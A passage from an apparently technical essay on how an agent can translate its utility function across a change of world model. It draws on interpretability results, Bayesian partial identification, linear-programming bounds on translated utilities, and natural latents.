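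The third reward is needed because more than one map can satisfy the first two. For example, a map on a list of incomes could exchange the lowest with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. The distribution of incomes stays the same, and applying the map twice returns every income to its starting point, but the map reverses every comparison of who earns more. Requiring the map to preserve the gaps between incomes rules out this exchange unless the distribution is symmetric.

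When Jha and colleagues dropped the third reward for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero. This is evidence of a tie between good and bad maps only if the bad maps satisfy the remaining rewards as well as the good one does. Training may instead have failed to find the good map. Accuracy also fell to zero when they skipped tuning the training settings, which doesn't affect which maps satisfy the rewards, and they describe the training as unstable and kept the best of several runs.

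Later work restricts the map. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the method to different people's brain responses to images and allows only rotations and reflections. These preserve all distances, which rules out a map like the one for incomes.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Clear evidence of ties between correspondences comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by finding a simpler algorithm inside it. Such an explanation includes a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. This map is a correspondence, with the network as the new model and the algorithm as the old one.

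Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for maps from each algorithm's internal variables to groups of neurons. To test a map, they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' values with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is demanding because it intervenes on the network's inner workings as well as checking its output. Even so, 159 maps passed perfectly, so at least one of the two algorithms had 80 or more.

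They also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 of these parts, each of which could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. This total excludes readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

The median number of maps found by the first method grew from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Extra neurons provide more places to map each variable. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one map. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of maps, at least up to four gates, seemingly because the extra tasks leave fewer options for placing the variables.

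These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large ones might behave differently. They also tested a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which implies at least that many for the whole network if it has any. The counts also don't show how much the maps disagree. An agent could ignore the choice among a thousand tied maps if they all gave its goal the same utility.

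More recent theoretical papers also describe this kind of ambiguity as general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given pair of causal models is not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions isn't enough to identify where a network represents each variable.

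### What the allowed maps have to do with it

Méloux and colleagues used simple maps on simple structures. If the maps are flexible enough, a good fit may mean nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that each hidden layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations, compute whatever the algorithm would have computed, and find activations that lead to the required output, so the network contributes little of the computation.

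Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task that requires working out which of two named people receives something. A flexible non-linear map fitted an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every step. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once training had finished. Only the fit of the linear maps therefore seems to depend on what the network has learned.

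The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the maps in the experiments worked on held-out examples, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the results. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more expressive maps make this more likely.

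The colour and text experiments had two advantages: the map had to preserve distances or similarities, and there were a great many of these to preserve. The number matters when the distances are noisy. Suppose that D′ is a copy of D with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each distance, and that a wrong one-to-one match changes the distances by a root-mean-square amount r. Over N pairs, the wrong match has a higher sum of squared differences than the correct match by Nr² on average, with a standard deviation of 2σr√N. The gap is r√N/(2σ) standard deviations. If r is a tenth of σ, 12 colours (66 pairs) give a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably, while 93 colours (4,278 pairs) give 3.3. If the wrong match is an exact symmetry of D, r is zero and adding colours does not help.

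Restricting the map can also settle the case of the coin. If φ must send each new state to a single old state rather than a mixture, a coin that shows heads half the time can only count as fair, so the ridge shrinks to a point. But a coin that shows heads 90 per cent of the time now has no correspondence, because no single kind of coin in the old model shows heads at that rate.

The data can't justify such a restriction when the excluded maps fit equally well. Sutter and colleagues conclude that once we allow nonlinear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. For a Bayesian agent, excluding a map means giving it a prior probability of zero.

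## What more data does to beliefs about the correspondence

An agent that excludes no map in advance and collects unlimited data will find out which ridge the correspondence is on, but no observation can determine its exact position on that ridge. In most cases, including the coin, the agent still learns something about the position.

### Splitting the correspondence in two

Let η stand for the product Wφ, which contains everything the data can determine, and let r be the position of φ on the ridge of correspondences that share this product. Together, η and r determine φ. The prior splits in the same way:

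P(η, r) = P(η) P(r | η)

The second factor is the conditional prior. The likelihood depends on φ only through η, so Bayes' rule gives

P(η, r | D) ∝ P(D | η) P(η) P(r | η)

For any fixed η, the first two factors on the right are constants, so P(r | η, D) equals P(r | η). Averaging over the agent's beliefs about η gives its beliefs about the position:

P(r | D) = ∫ P(r | η) P(η | D) dη

So the posterior for the position is its prior conditional on the determined part, averaged over the posterior for that part. This holds for any amount of data and any proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one.

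The result comes from econometrics, where many models leave some parameters undetermined. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace it back at least to Joseph Kadane in 1974 and also credit Poirier (1998), *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. (Moon and Schorfheide write φ for the determined part, which is η above.) A Bayesian can always analyse a model with undetermined parameters by starting from a proper prior, but Poirier warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data will leave beliefs about some quantities unchanged.

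### What single tosses teach about the coin

In the coin example, the old model has two-headed, two-tailed and fair coins, and the agent can toss each coin only once. Let h be the frequency of heads in the new state and f the weight on the fair coin. The other two weights follow from these, so the column of φ is

(h − f/2, 1 − h − f/2, f)

No weight can be negative, so the position on the ridge, f, lies between 0 and twice the smaller of h and 1 − h, where h is the determined part.

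Suppose the agent starts with all combinations of the three weights equally likely. For a given h, every allowed value of f is then equally likely. The agent's average value for f changes with the data as follows:

| Tosses seen | Half are heads | 90 per cent are heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 0.496 | 0.100 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent learns something about f because the data move the ends of the ridge. At 90 per cent heads, for example, it can rule out any f above 0.2. But the data never change the relative weights of two points on the same ridge. At h = 0.5, f = 0.2 and f = 0.8 start out equally likely and stay that way.

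A second agent might favour fair coins, with a prior density proportional to f. Its average approaches 0.667 if half of the tosses are heads and 0.133 if 90 per cent are. The two agents' averages end up 0.167 apart in the first case and 0.033 apart in the second. The agents never agree on the shape of the distribution, but this matters less when the ridge is short.

### How fast beliefs approach the conditional prior

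Moon and Schorfheide prove a bound on how far the posterior can be from its limit. Choose any set of positions, and let H(η) be the conditional prior probability of that set. After n observations, let η̂ be the value of η that fits the data best. If n is large enough, the posterior probability of the set differs from H(η̂) by at most

M / √n

for some constant M. They assume that the best estimate converges, that the likelihood and the prior density are smooth, and that the prior density is positive near the true η. H must also be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in η can't cause a sudden jump in H. In their *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012), they extend the convergence to the whole distribution, although without this rate.

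The table shows the same rate. When half of the tosses are heads, the distance to the limit falls from 0.038 after 100 tosses to 0.004 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller. (The agent's prior density for h has a corner at 0.5, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, but here this doesn't change the rate.)

Bayesian and classical intervals also no longer match in these models. In Moon and Schorfheide's example, measurements scatter around an unknown mean μ, and the quantity of interest θ lies between μ and μ + λ, where λ is known. The prior for θ given μ is uniform over that range. With λ = 1, a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 measurements and an estimated μ of 0, the agent's 90 per cent credible interval for θ runs from 0.05 to 0.95, strictly inside the range from 0 to 1 that the data allow. A 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.013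 to 1.013, slightly wider than the range the data allow.

The confidence interval has to be longer because it must cover θ in 90 per cent of samples wherever θ lies, including at the end of the range. If θ equals μ, the estimate of μ is too high half of the time, and an interval that began at the estimate would then miss θ. The credible interval only has to contain 90 per cent of the agent's probability, so in large samples it can leave out values near the ends even though they fit the data as well as those in the middle.

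For the coin at h = 0.5, the same reasoning gives a 90 per cent interval for f from 0.05 to 0.95. If all the coins are fair, f is 1, and the interval excludes it however many coins the agent tosses. In the published version of their paper, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) therefore recommend reporting the estimated range and the conditional prior alongside any credible set. This seems like good advice for an agent too, since an interval alone doesn't show whether the data or the prior excluded a value.

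Their larger example is a simulated game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. Sometimes each firm could make a profit alone but not if both entered. The model doesn't determine which firm enters in that case, so a parameter α gives the probability that it is the first. The model has five unknowns (two profit parameters for each firm, and α), but the observed outcomes supply only three independent frequencies. In the simulation, neither firm entered in 7 per cent of markets, only the first entered in 48 per cent, only the second in 33 per cent, and both in 12 per cent.

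Moon and Schorfheide analysed samples from this game, in which the true value of α was 0.7, using priors for α centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After 50 markets, the three priors gave practically the same beliefs about the frequencies and somewhat different beliefs about the profit parameters. Most of the remaining uncertainty about profits came from uncertainty about the frequencies. After 1,000 markets, the posterior was concentrated near the set of parameters consistent with the estimated frequencies. The prior on α then accounted for more of the remaining uncertainty, so a disagreement between two agents may become easier to see as they collect data.

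### Agreement about the ridge itself

Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, extends these results to agents that use a substitute for the likelihood. He considers a variable that we observe only after its values have been rounded down to whole numbers. Its mean must lie between the mean of the rounded values and that mean plus one. These bounds are enough to score each candidate mean without modelling the full distribution. Under his conditions, the limiting posterior is zero outside the region that the data allow and follows the prior inside it.

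An agent may need such a substitute if the old model gives probability zero to some long sequence of observations, as in de Blanc's corridor. The agent could score the old model one step at a time, but this method would still have to meet Jiang's conditions. Jiang also notes that combining separate bodies of data means intersecting the regions they allow. Likewise, a new sensor that adds rows to W would leave only the maps that fit both the old readings and the new ones.

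The ridge is a function of η, so the data can determine the ridge but not a position on it. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, use this to construct credible sets for the whole set of allowed values. These credible sets need no prior over positions, and in large samples they also work as confidence sets. The conditional prior affects which parts of the set of allowed values seem more likely, but not where its boundary is.

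*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends this approach to models in which the determined part is a whole function instead of a short list of numbers. Tamer and Walker prove that, as data accumulate, the posterior for the allowed set concentrates around the true set and the influence of its prior vanishes. The agent can also calculate the posterior probability that the allowed set is empty. They show that, given enough data, a high probability is a reliable sign that the model is wrong. For a translation, an empty set would mean that no correspondence fits. Two agents with different priors can therefore come to agree that a translation exists and what forms it could take, but still disagree about which one to use.

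### Indirect learning

If half of the tosses are heads, f can still take any value from 0 to 1. The average in the table nevertheless rises from 0.333 to 0.5, because the agent's initial density for f, 2(1 − f), favours low values and becomes flat in the limit. High values of f become more probable because they make the observed frequency more likely. If nearly all the coins are fair, h has to be close to 0.5, whereas a mixture of trick coins could give any frequency.

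Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, calls this indirect learning. It happens when the prior makes the position depend on the determined part. Florens and Simoni make the same distinction. Once we know the determined part, we can learn nothing more about the position from the data, but until then we may still learn something about it.

Indirect learning can look like evidence for an assumption that no data can test. Gustafson uses a survey in which 787 people gave blood for an HIV test, with 699 results negative, 52 positive and 36 missing. Depending on the missing results, between 6.6 and 11.2 per cent of the sample was positive. If all values for the share of positives among the missing results start out equally likely, they stay equally likely whatever the data are.

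Gustafson then adds the hypothesis that results are missing at random, so that the infection rate is the same among missing and observed results. The data raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.789, because the two hypotheses had different priors for m, the share of missing results. The original prior had a density of 6m(1 − m), which favours values near a half, while the new one was uniform. Only 4.6 per cent of results were missing, which was more likely under the uniform prior. With the same prior for m under both hypotheses, the odds would have stayed even. More data would not settle which hypothesis is true, because the factor by which the odds change approaches 1/(6m(1 − m)), which is finite for any m between 0 and 1 and never falls below two thirds.

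For a correspondence, the effect can be much larger if the prior gives a simple map a positive probability of its own. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between the hypothesis that every coin is fair and the spread-out prior used in the table. If exactly half of the tosses are heads, the odds for the all-fair hypothesis rise to about 4 to 1 after 100 tosses and 40 to 1 after 10,000, and they keep growing without limit. Yet no toss could distinguish fair coins from an equal mixture of the two trick coins. The odds for the mixture hypothesis would rise by the same factor, because it also predicts h = 0.5.

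The decomposition still holds in this case, but the conditional prior jumps to the simple hypothesis when h is exactly 0.5. This breaks the condition that H be Lipschitz, so the 1/√n bound doesn't apply. The agent has good evidence that h is 0.5, but whether this favours fair coins depends entirely on whether the agent's prior also singled out the equal mixture.

### Why the shape of the ridge can matter

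The predictive fit Wφ is linear in φ, so the ridges for neighbouring values of η are parallel. The correspondences whose predictions are within some small distance of η form a thin band around the ridge, and the band has the same thickness along its whole length, apart from small effects at the ends. We can therefore find the conditional prior by restricting the prior density to the ridge and rescaling it to total one. This is why equal weight on all columns of φ led to equal weight on all allowed values of f.

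This rule fails when the fit isn't linear. Suppose an agent translates in two steps. The new state counts as an intermediate state with probability x, and the intermediate state counts as the old state of interest with probability y. If there is no other route and the data determine only the product xy, the ridge is a curve in the square of possible values of x and y. If the agent also has a goal about the intermediate state, its utilities depend on the position along the curve.

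Assume that all points in the square start out equally likely and that xy = 0.25. The curve runs from x = 0.25, y = 1 to x = 1, y = 0.25. The band of points whose product is close to 0.25 is thicker in the middle, because a small step across the curve changes the product less there. The middle therefore gets about 1.46 times as much probability per unit of length as the ends, even though the prior was flat.

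Laplace's method gives the general rule. Near the ridge, we replace the log-likelihood with a quadratic function of the distance from it and integrate across the ridge. The probability at each point, per unit of length, is then proportional to

prior density / √(det C)

where C contains the second derivatives of minus the log-likelihood in the directions across the ridge. Parts of the ridge with flatter surroundings gain weight. Jiang's theorem leaves room for such an effect through an additional factor, which he thinks may be related to second derivatives, but this factor equals 1 in all his examples.

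The method breaks down where the curvature across the ridge falls to zero. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with such points. In a regular model with k determined parameters, the posterior mass near the best fit, before we rescale it to a total of one, shrinks like n^(−k/2). Near a singular point it shrinks like

n^(−λ) (log n)^(m − 1)

where λ can be smaller than k/2, and the whole number m is at least one. (This λ and m have nothing to do with those used above.) Points with the smallest λ eventually dominate, and among those with the same λ, the ones with the largest m do.

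We can see this in the two-step translation if the true value of xy is zero. The ridge then consists of two edges of the square, x = 0 and y = 0, which meet at a corner. All its points have λ = 1/2, but m is 2 at the corner and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior probability near the corner grows relative to the rest in proportion to log n. Suppose each observation equals xy plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the observations average exactly zero. After a million observations, about 39 per cent of the posterior has both x and y below 0.1. After a trillion, 68 per cent does. If the probability were spread evenly along the two edges, the figure would be 10 per cent.

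The data still contain no direct information about position on the ridge. The same percentages follow from the decomposition, because the conditional prior for x, given xy = c, has a density proportional to 1/x between c and 1. As the plausible values of c shrink, this density moves towards the corner. A prior that looks neutral can therefore be very informative about position on the ridge. Moon and Schorfheide also warn about this. In their game, the priors for the profit parameters were nearly flat, but the conditional priors were so narrow that the original priors could not be seen on the same graph.

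Curvature doesn't affect the odds between two correspondences related by a symmetry. Suppose structural fit has reduced the sealed lamp's correspondences to the identity and the swap, and the agent prefers the identity by 3 to 1. Both give every possible body of data the same probability, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many observations the agent makes. If each peak has some width, the relabelling maps the surroundings of one onto those of the other, with the same curvature and volume. The odds between the two peaks then stay exactly the same if the prior favours each point around the identity over its mirror image by the same ratio. Otherwise, the odds can shift slightly as the peaks narrow. Peaks that aren't related by a symmetry can differ in width, and the wider one gains probability relative to the other.

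### Priors that don't add up to one

Statisticians sometimes use an improper prior, which has an infinite total, because enough data can still produce a proper posterior. In the decomposition, the likelihood multiplies P(η) and can make its infinite total finite. But the likelihood doesn't vary with r, so if the conditional prior P(r | η) has an infinite total, the posterior does too.

A uniform prior over the entries of φ is safe if both models have finitely many states, because every entry lies between 0 and 1. It can fail if the old model has infinitely many. For example, if the old model is an endless row of identical cells, a map that fits the data still fits after being shifted by any number of cells. An agent that treats all the shifts as equally likely has no proper posterior, however long it explores.

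Even a short ridge can have this problem if the density rises too steeply. For the coin at h = 0.5, a conditional prior proportional to 1/f has an infinite total near f = 0. An agent could avoid this by excluding values below a cutoff, but then the cutoff determines the result. The median of f is the square root of the cutoff, so it is 10⁻³ for a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ for a cutoff of 10⁻¹². No number of single tosses would correct either median. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) cite a similar warning by Gelfand and Sahu, who found that nearly improper priors lead to badly behaved posteriors.

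### When the tie is not quite exact

Suppose one correspondence predicts better than another by an average of 0.000001 nats (units of natural log likelihood) per observation. Each observation then moves the log odds in favor of the better one by that much on average. Overturning prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes log 1000, or about 6.9 nats, and therefore about 6.9 million observations. This takes 80 days at one observation per second and nearly 19,000 years at one per day.

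This is only the average case. When two predictions are this similar, the variance of the change in log odds is about twice its mean. After 6.9 million observations, the agent still has about a one in two chance of favouring the wrong map. It needs about 19 million before the expected change exceeds 6.9 nats by two standard deviations. The leaking lamp's sensor reads bright with probability 0.501 or 0.499, which gives an advantage of 0.000008 nats per reading, so the average case there is about 860,000 readings.

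The agent's beliefs can seem settled long before this. Suppose the machine in the coin example lets the agent toss one coin in a million twice and destroys the rest after one toss. A few thousand coins are enough to estimate h well, after which the agent's beliefs about f stay close to the conditional prior. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.1 when half the coins are fair, the agent needs about 75 second tosses, and therefore about 75 million coins.

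The usual large-sample approximations are unreliable in this situation. In *Frequentist Inference in Weakly Identified DSGE Models*, Guerrón-Quintana, Inoue and Kilian study models of whole economies where the data provide little information about some parameters. They show that the posterior need not become normal even in large samples, and that its highest point is not a consistent estimate of the true values.

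The post *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), on Columbia University's statistics blog, argues against any strict definition of identification. With a proper prior, "everything's a little bit identified", and with finite data nothing is fully identified. The post favors tools that measure how much the prior matters. For two nearly tied maps, a simple way to measure this is to multiply the number of observations the agent expects to make by one map's average advantage per observation, in nats, and compare the result with the log of the prior odds. An agent that expects a million observations at 0.000001 nats each can expect to move its log odds by 1, which could overturn a mild preference but not odds of 1,000 to 1.

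## Which utilities depend on the prior and which do not

An agent can sometimes translate its utility function without ever learning which map is right. Suppose the agent in the coin example values a coin by its chance of showing heads, which is 1 for a two-headed coin, 0 for a two-tailed coin and 0.5 for a fair one. A new state whose coins show heads half the time is then worth 0.5 whether the coins are all fair or an equal mixture of the two trick coins. If the agent instead values fairness itself, the state's utility depends on the map. It is 1 under the map where the coins are all fair and 0 under the map where they are trick coins.

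### The predictive span

Write the old utility function as a row of numbers U, with one entry for each old state. The translated utility is then the product U' = Uφ. Suppose that U is a weighted sum of rows of the test matrix W, so that U = cW for some list of weights c. Then

U' = cWφ = cη

where η is Wφ, the part of the correspondence that the data determine. Every φ on the ridge has the same η, so they all give the same U'. The utilities of this form make up the predictive span. For these utilities the agent doesn't even need to look for φ. It can run the tests from new state j, estimate how often each one succeeds, and add up the results with the weights in c.

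Now suppose U lies outside the span. Then there is a vector v, with one entry for each old state, such that Wv = 0 but Uv ≠ 0. The entries of v sum to zero because one row of W is the row of ones for the trivial test. If some fitting correspondence gives every old state positive weight in the column for new state j, we can add a small multiple εv to that column. Its entries stay non-negative and still sum to one, and no prediction changes. But U'(j) changes by εUv, so U' varies along the ridge.

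For single tosses of the coin, with the states in the order two-headed, two-tailed, fair, v is (1, 1, −2). Adding v moves weight from the fair coin equally to the two trick coins. The chance of heads, (1, 0, 0.5), is a row of W, and its dot product with v is 0. The dot product of fairness, (0, 0, 1), with v is −2.

The condition about positive weight is needed because the entries of φ can't be negative. If a new state's coins always show heads, only the column (1, 0, 0) fits, so even an agent that values fairness has a definite utility of zero for that state. To get an exact rule for a given new state, we delete from U and W every old state to which no fitting column gives any weight. The new state's utility is the same for all fitting maps if and only if what is left of U is a weighted sum of the rows of what is left of W.

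*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) proves a result of this form. The main step in the proof is to average fitting columns, one for each remaining old state, chosen to give that state positive weight. The average also fits and gives positive weight to every remaining state, so the argument with v applies again.

That paper deals with data on several yes-or-no conditions, some of which are missing from some records. The average number of conditions that hold is identified, because it is the sum of their separate frequencies. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that at least k of them hold is not identified for any k. An agent that gains a point for each condition that holds could therefore translate its goal without relying on its prior, but an agent that needs at least k of them to hold would have to rely on it.

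### Estimable functions

Statisticians have long used the same test in linear regression, and they call a quantity that passes it estimable. Gilmour (2020), in *Theory of Linear Models*, considers a data matrix X and unknown coefficients β. A weighted sum of the coefficients, c′β, is the same in every best-fitting solution if and only if c lies in the row space of X.

In one of his examples, each measurement is the sum of a baseline, the effect of one of two treatments, and noise. Adding 1 to the baseline and subtracting 1 from both effects leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the individual effects. The difference between the effects can be estimated, and it is the same under any convention a statistician uses to fix the individual values. The parallel isn't perfect, because regression coefficients can be negative, so there is no edge like the one where fairness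 has to be worth zero.

If W has full column rank, as in de Blanc's corridor, every utility is in the predictive span. For the sealed lamp, W has rank one, so the span contains only constant utilities, and any preference between on and off depends on the prior.

The span also depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can toss the same coin twice, W gains the row (1, 0, 0.25) for two heads, and fairness becomes a weighted sum of rows:

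(0, 0, 1) = 4 × [(1, 0, 0.5) − (1, 0, 0.25)]

The agent can then calculate the value of a new state by subtracting the frequency of two heads from the frequency of heads on the first toss and multiplying the difference by four.

The translation of a utility in the span does not depend on the prior, but it can still be wrong. Suppose that in a new state, someone has stuck a picture of heads over the camera. The old model has no state for a covered camera, and the only column that fits is (1, 0, 0), so an agent that values the chance of heads gives this state a utility of 1. De Blanc objects to reward signals because they are only a proxy, and the same objection applies here to a utility function that he would have allowed.

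### How far the prior can move a utility

A utility outside the span usually has some limits. For new state j, the fitting columns x are those that reproduce its predictions, η_j. The lowest and highest possible values of U'(j) are therefore the minimum and maximum of

Σ_i U(i) x_i, subject to Wx = η_j and every x_i ≥ 0

The row of ones in W already makes the entries of x add up to one. A finite set of rows spans all the others, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) sets up the same problem for treatment effects, where q is an unknown list of probabilities, the data determine only Bq for a known matrix B, and the target is a weighted sum of the entries of q.

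Every value between the two limits is possible too. Joel Horowitz explains the reason in *The ET Interview* (2024): the region of allowed solutions is convex, so the interval has no holes. For the coin, the programme gives these ranges, where h is the frequency of heads in the new state:

| What the agent values | Old utility | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
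| Fairness | (0, 0, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Two-headed coins | (1, 0, 0) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 |

The conditional prior then determines where in each range the utility falls. In the earlier coin example, one agent started with all mixtures equally likely and the other favoured fair coins. At h = 0.5, their utilities for the state approach 0.5 and 0.667 respectively if they value fairness. If they value two-headed coins, their utilities are 0.25 and 0.167. If they value the chance of heads, both utilities are 0.5.

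Duality, a standard result in linear programming, also gives the limits without considering any maps. The highest possible U'(j) equals the smallest translated value of any utility in the predictive span that is at least as high as U for every old state. At h = 0.8 the best choice is twice the chance of tails, which is worth 0 for a two-headed coin, 1 for a fair coin and 2 for a two-tailed coin. This is never below the value of fairness, and its translation is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. So if an agent sees heads on 80 per cent of single tosses, the translated value of fairness in that state is at most 0.4, whatever the agent's prior.

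*Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) notes that when the constraints apply to each case separately, each case can be solved with its own small linear programme. The agent can solve one programme per new state if it knows which state it starts each trial in. If it has only beliefs about that state, the data constrain the columns of φ jointly, so a single programme has to cover all of them.

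The agent must estimate η from data, so it must also estimate the limits. According to Horowitz, putting consistent estimates into the programme gives consistent estimates of its limits, but complications arise because several corners of the allowed region can be optimal or nearly so. The coin has this problem at h = 0.5. The highest possible weight on the fair coin peaks there at 1, so the estimate of this limit can only err downward. After 100 tosses the estimate averages about 0.92, and an estimate that low would wrongly exclude the possibility that all the coins are fair.

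These ranges assume that the agent judges maps only by their predictions. If it also requires structural fit, and the old model has an automorphism, the best maps may form a few separate points instead of a continuous ridge. The translation of a utility function then doesn't depend on the prior if the function gives equal values to any states that the automorphism exchanges. In the version of the corridor where the agent only steps in random directions and sees only whether it is at an end, a goal of standing at either end has one translation, but a goal of standing at the right end has two, which send the agent to opposite ends.

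### Splitting a utility function

Most utility functions outside the span are partly predictive. We can write such a utility U as U_P + U_R, where U_P is the utility in the span with the smallest sum of squared differences from U over the old states. The data determine the translation of U_P. Only the translation of U_R depends on the prior, and the linear programme limits how much.

An agent that wants two-headed coins has the utility (1, 0, 0), which splits into

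(5/6, −1/6, 1/3) + (1/6, 1/6, −1/3)

The first part translates to h − 1/6, so all such agents agree that each extra percentage point of heads adds 0.01 to this part. The second translates to 1/6 − f/2, where f is the weight on the fair coin, and their priors can make them disagree about this part. For an agent that values fairness, the predictive part is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a constant that can't affect any choice, so everything the agent cares about is in the remainder.

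This split weights errors in all the old states equally. A different weighting would shift some predictive utility from one part to the other, but the total would stay the same, so the choice of weighting matters only if we discard the remainder.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, derive both the test and the split by asking a different question, which is when a predictive state representation, which has no hidden states, can express a reward function that a designer has written on hidden states. If the model's reward must be a weighted sum of test probabilities, the model can express the designer's function if and only if the reward for each action lies in their version of the predictive span. Otherwise, the closest approximation is the projection, U_P.

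In their main example, an agent in a corridor of five cells should pick up a load at one end, put it down at the other, and keep going back and forth. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the loading end empty or at the unloading end with a load. The agent can tell whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Each cell therefore corresponds to two hidden states that make identical predictions. The projection averages their rewards, so being at either end is worth 0.5 with or without a load. The best plan for this reward is to walk to one end and stay there.

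Baisero and Amato checked 63 small problems, most of them from a public collection, and found that 8 failed the test. In all eight, the projection changed some state's reward by at least half the size of the largest reward. In five of the six they could solve, the best plan for the projected reward did worse on the real task than the best plan for the real reward. In the loading problem, the plan for the projected reward scored 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best plan and 1.2 for random moves.

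The other 55 problems passed, so goals on hidden states are often safe, at least in textbook problems with few states. This is weak evidence about translation in general, because nobody chose the problems to study changes of world model. Earlier researchers avoided the difficulty by letting the agent observe its reward, which adds rows to W and brings the reward into the span. Baisero and Amato object that agents often receive rewards during training but not afterwards. An agent whose utility is about coins or diamonds also lacks such observations unless someone builds an instrument that displays its utility.

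### Hidden variables that reappear in other models

The span test starts from a particular old model and a map into it. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which hidden variables an agent can be sure of finding in any other model that makes the same predictions. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about anything else. Each observation can be a large collection of readings, for example from different times or places. Alice explains the observations with a hidden variable Λ_A, and Bob explains them with a different one, Λ_B.

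Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so the variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to work out Λ without the other, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any chunk of the gas that isn't too small gives a good estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

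Their first theorem states that a mediator determines every redundant variable. To see why in the case of two observations, let Λ be a mediator, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which means Λ′ is a function of Λ.

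The second theorem concerns translation between two agents whose hidden variables are both mediators. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

One direction follows from the first theorem. If Λ_A is a natural latent, it is redundant, and Bob's variable is a mediator, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. This argument requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Alice's variable is a function of the observations, and f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) also holds for Bob because he gives the observations the same probabilities.

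For the other direction, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. This is a legitimate mediator, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left in it to depend on X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, her variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it must also be a function of X₂. These two facts together are the redundancy condition. (We do have to assume that Alice's variable is a mediator. A constant is a function of every variable Bob could have, but it usually explains nothing.)

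If both agents use natural latents over the same two observations, each agent's latent is a function of the other's. The agents may name the values differently, but they divide up the possibilities in the same way.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one of the observations, where the result of a fair coin flip counts as one bit. The mediation error is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ after we know Λ. If these errors are at most ε_red and ε_med, the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains once we know the mediator is at most

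ε_med + 2ε_red

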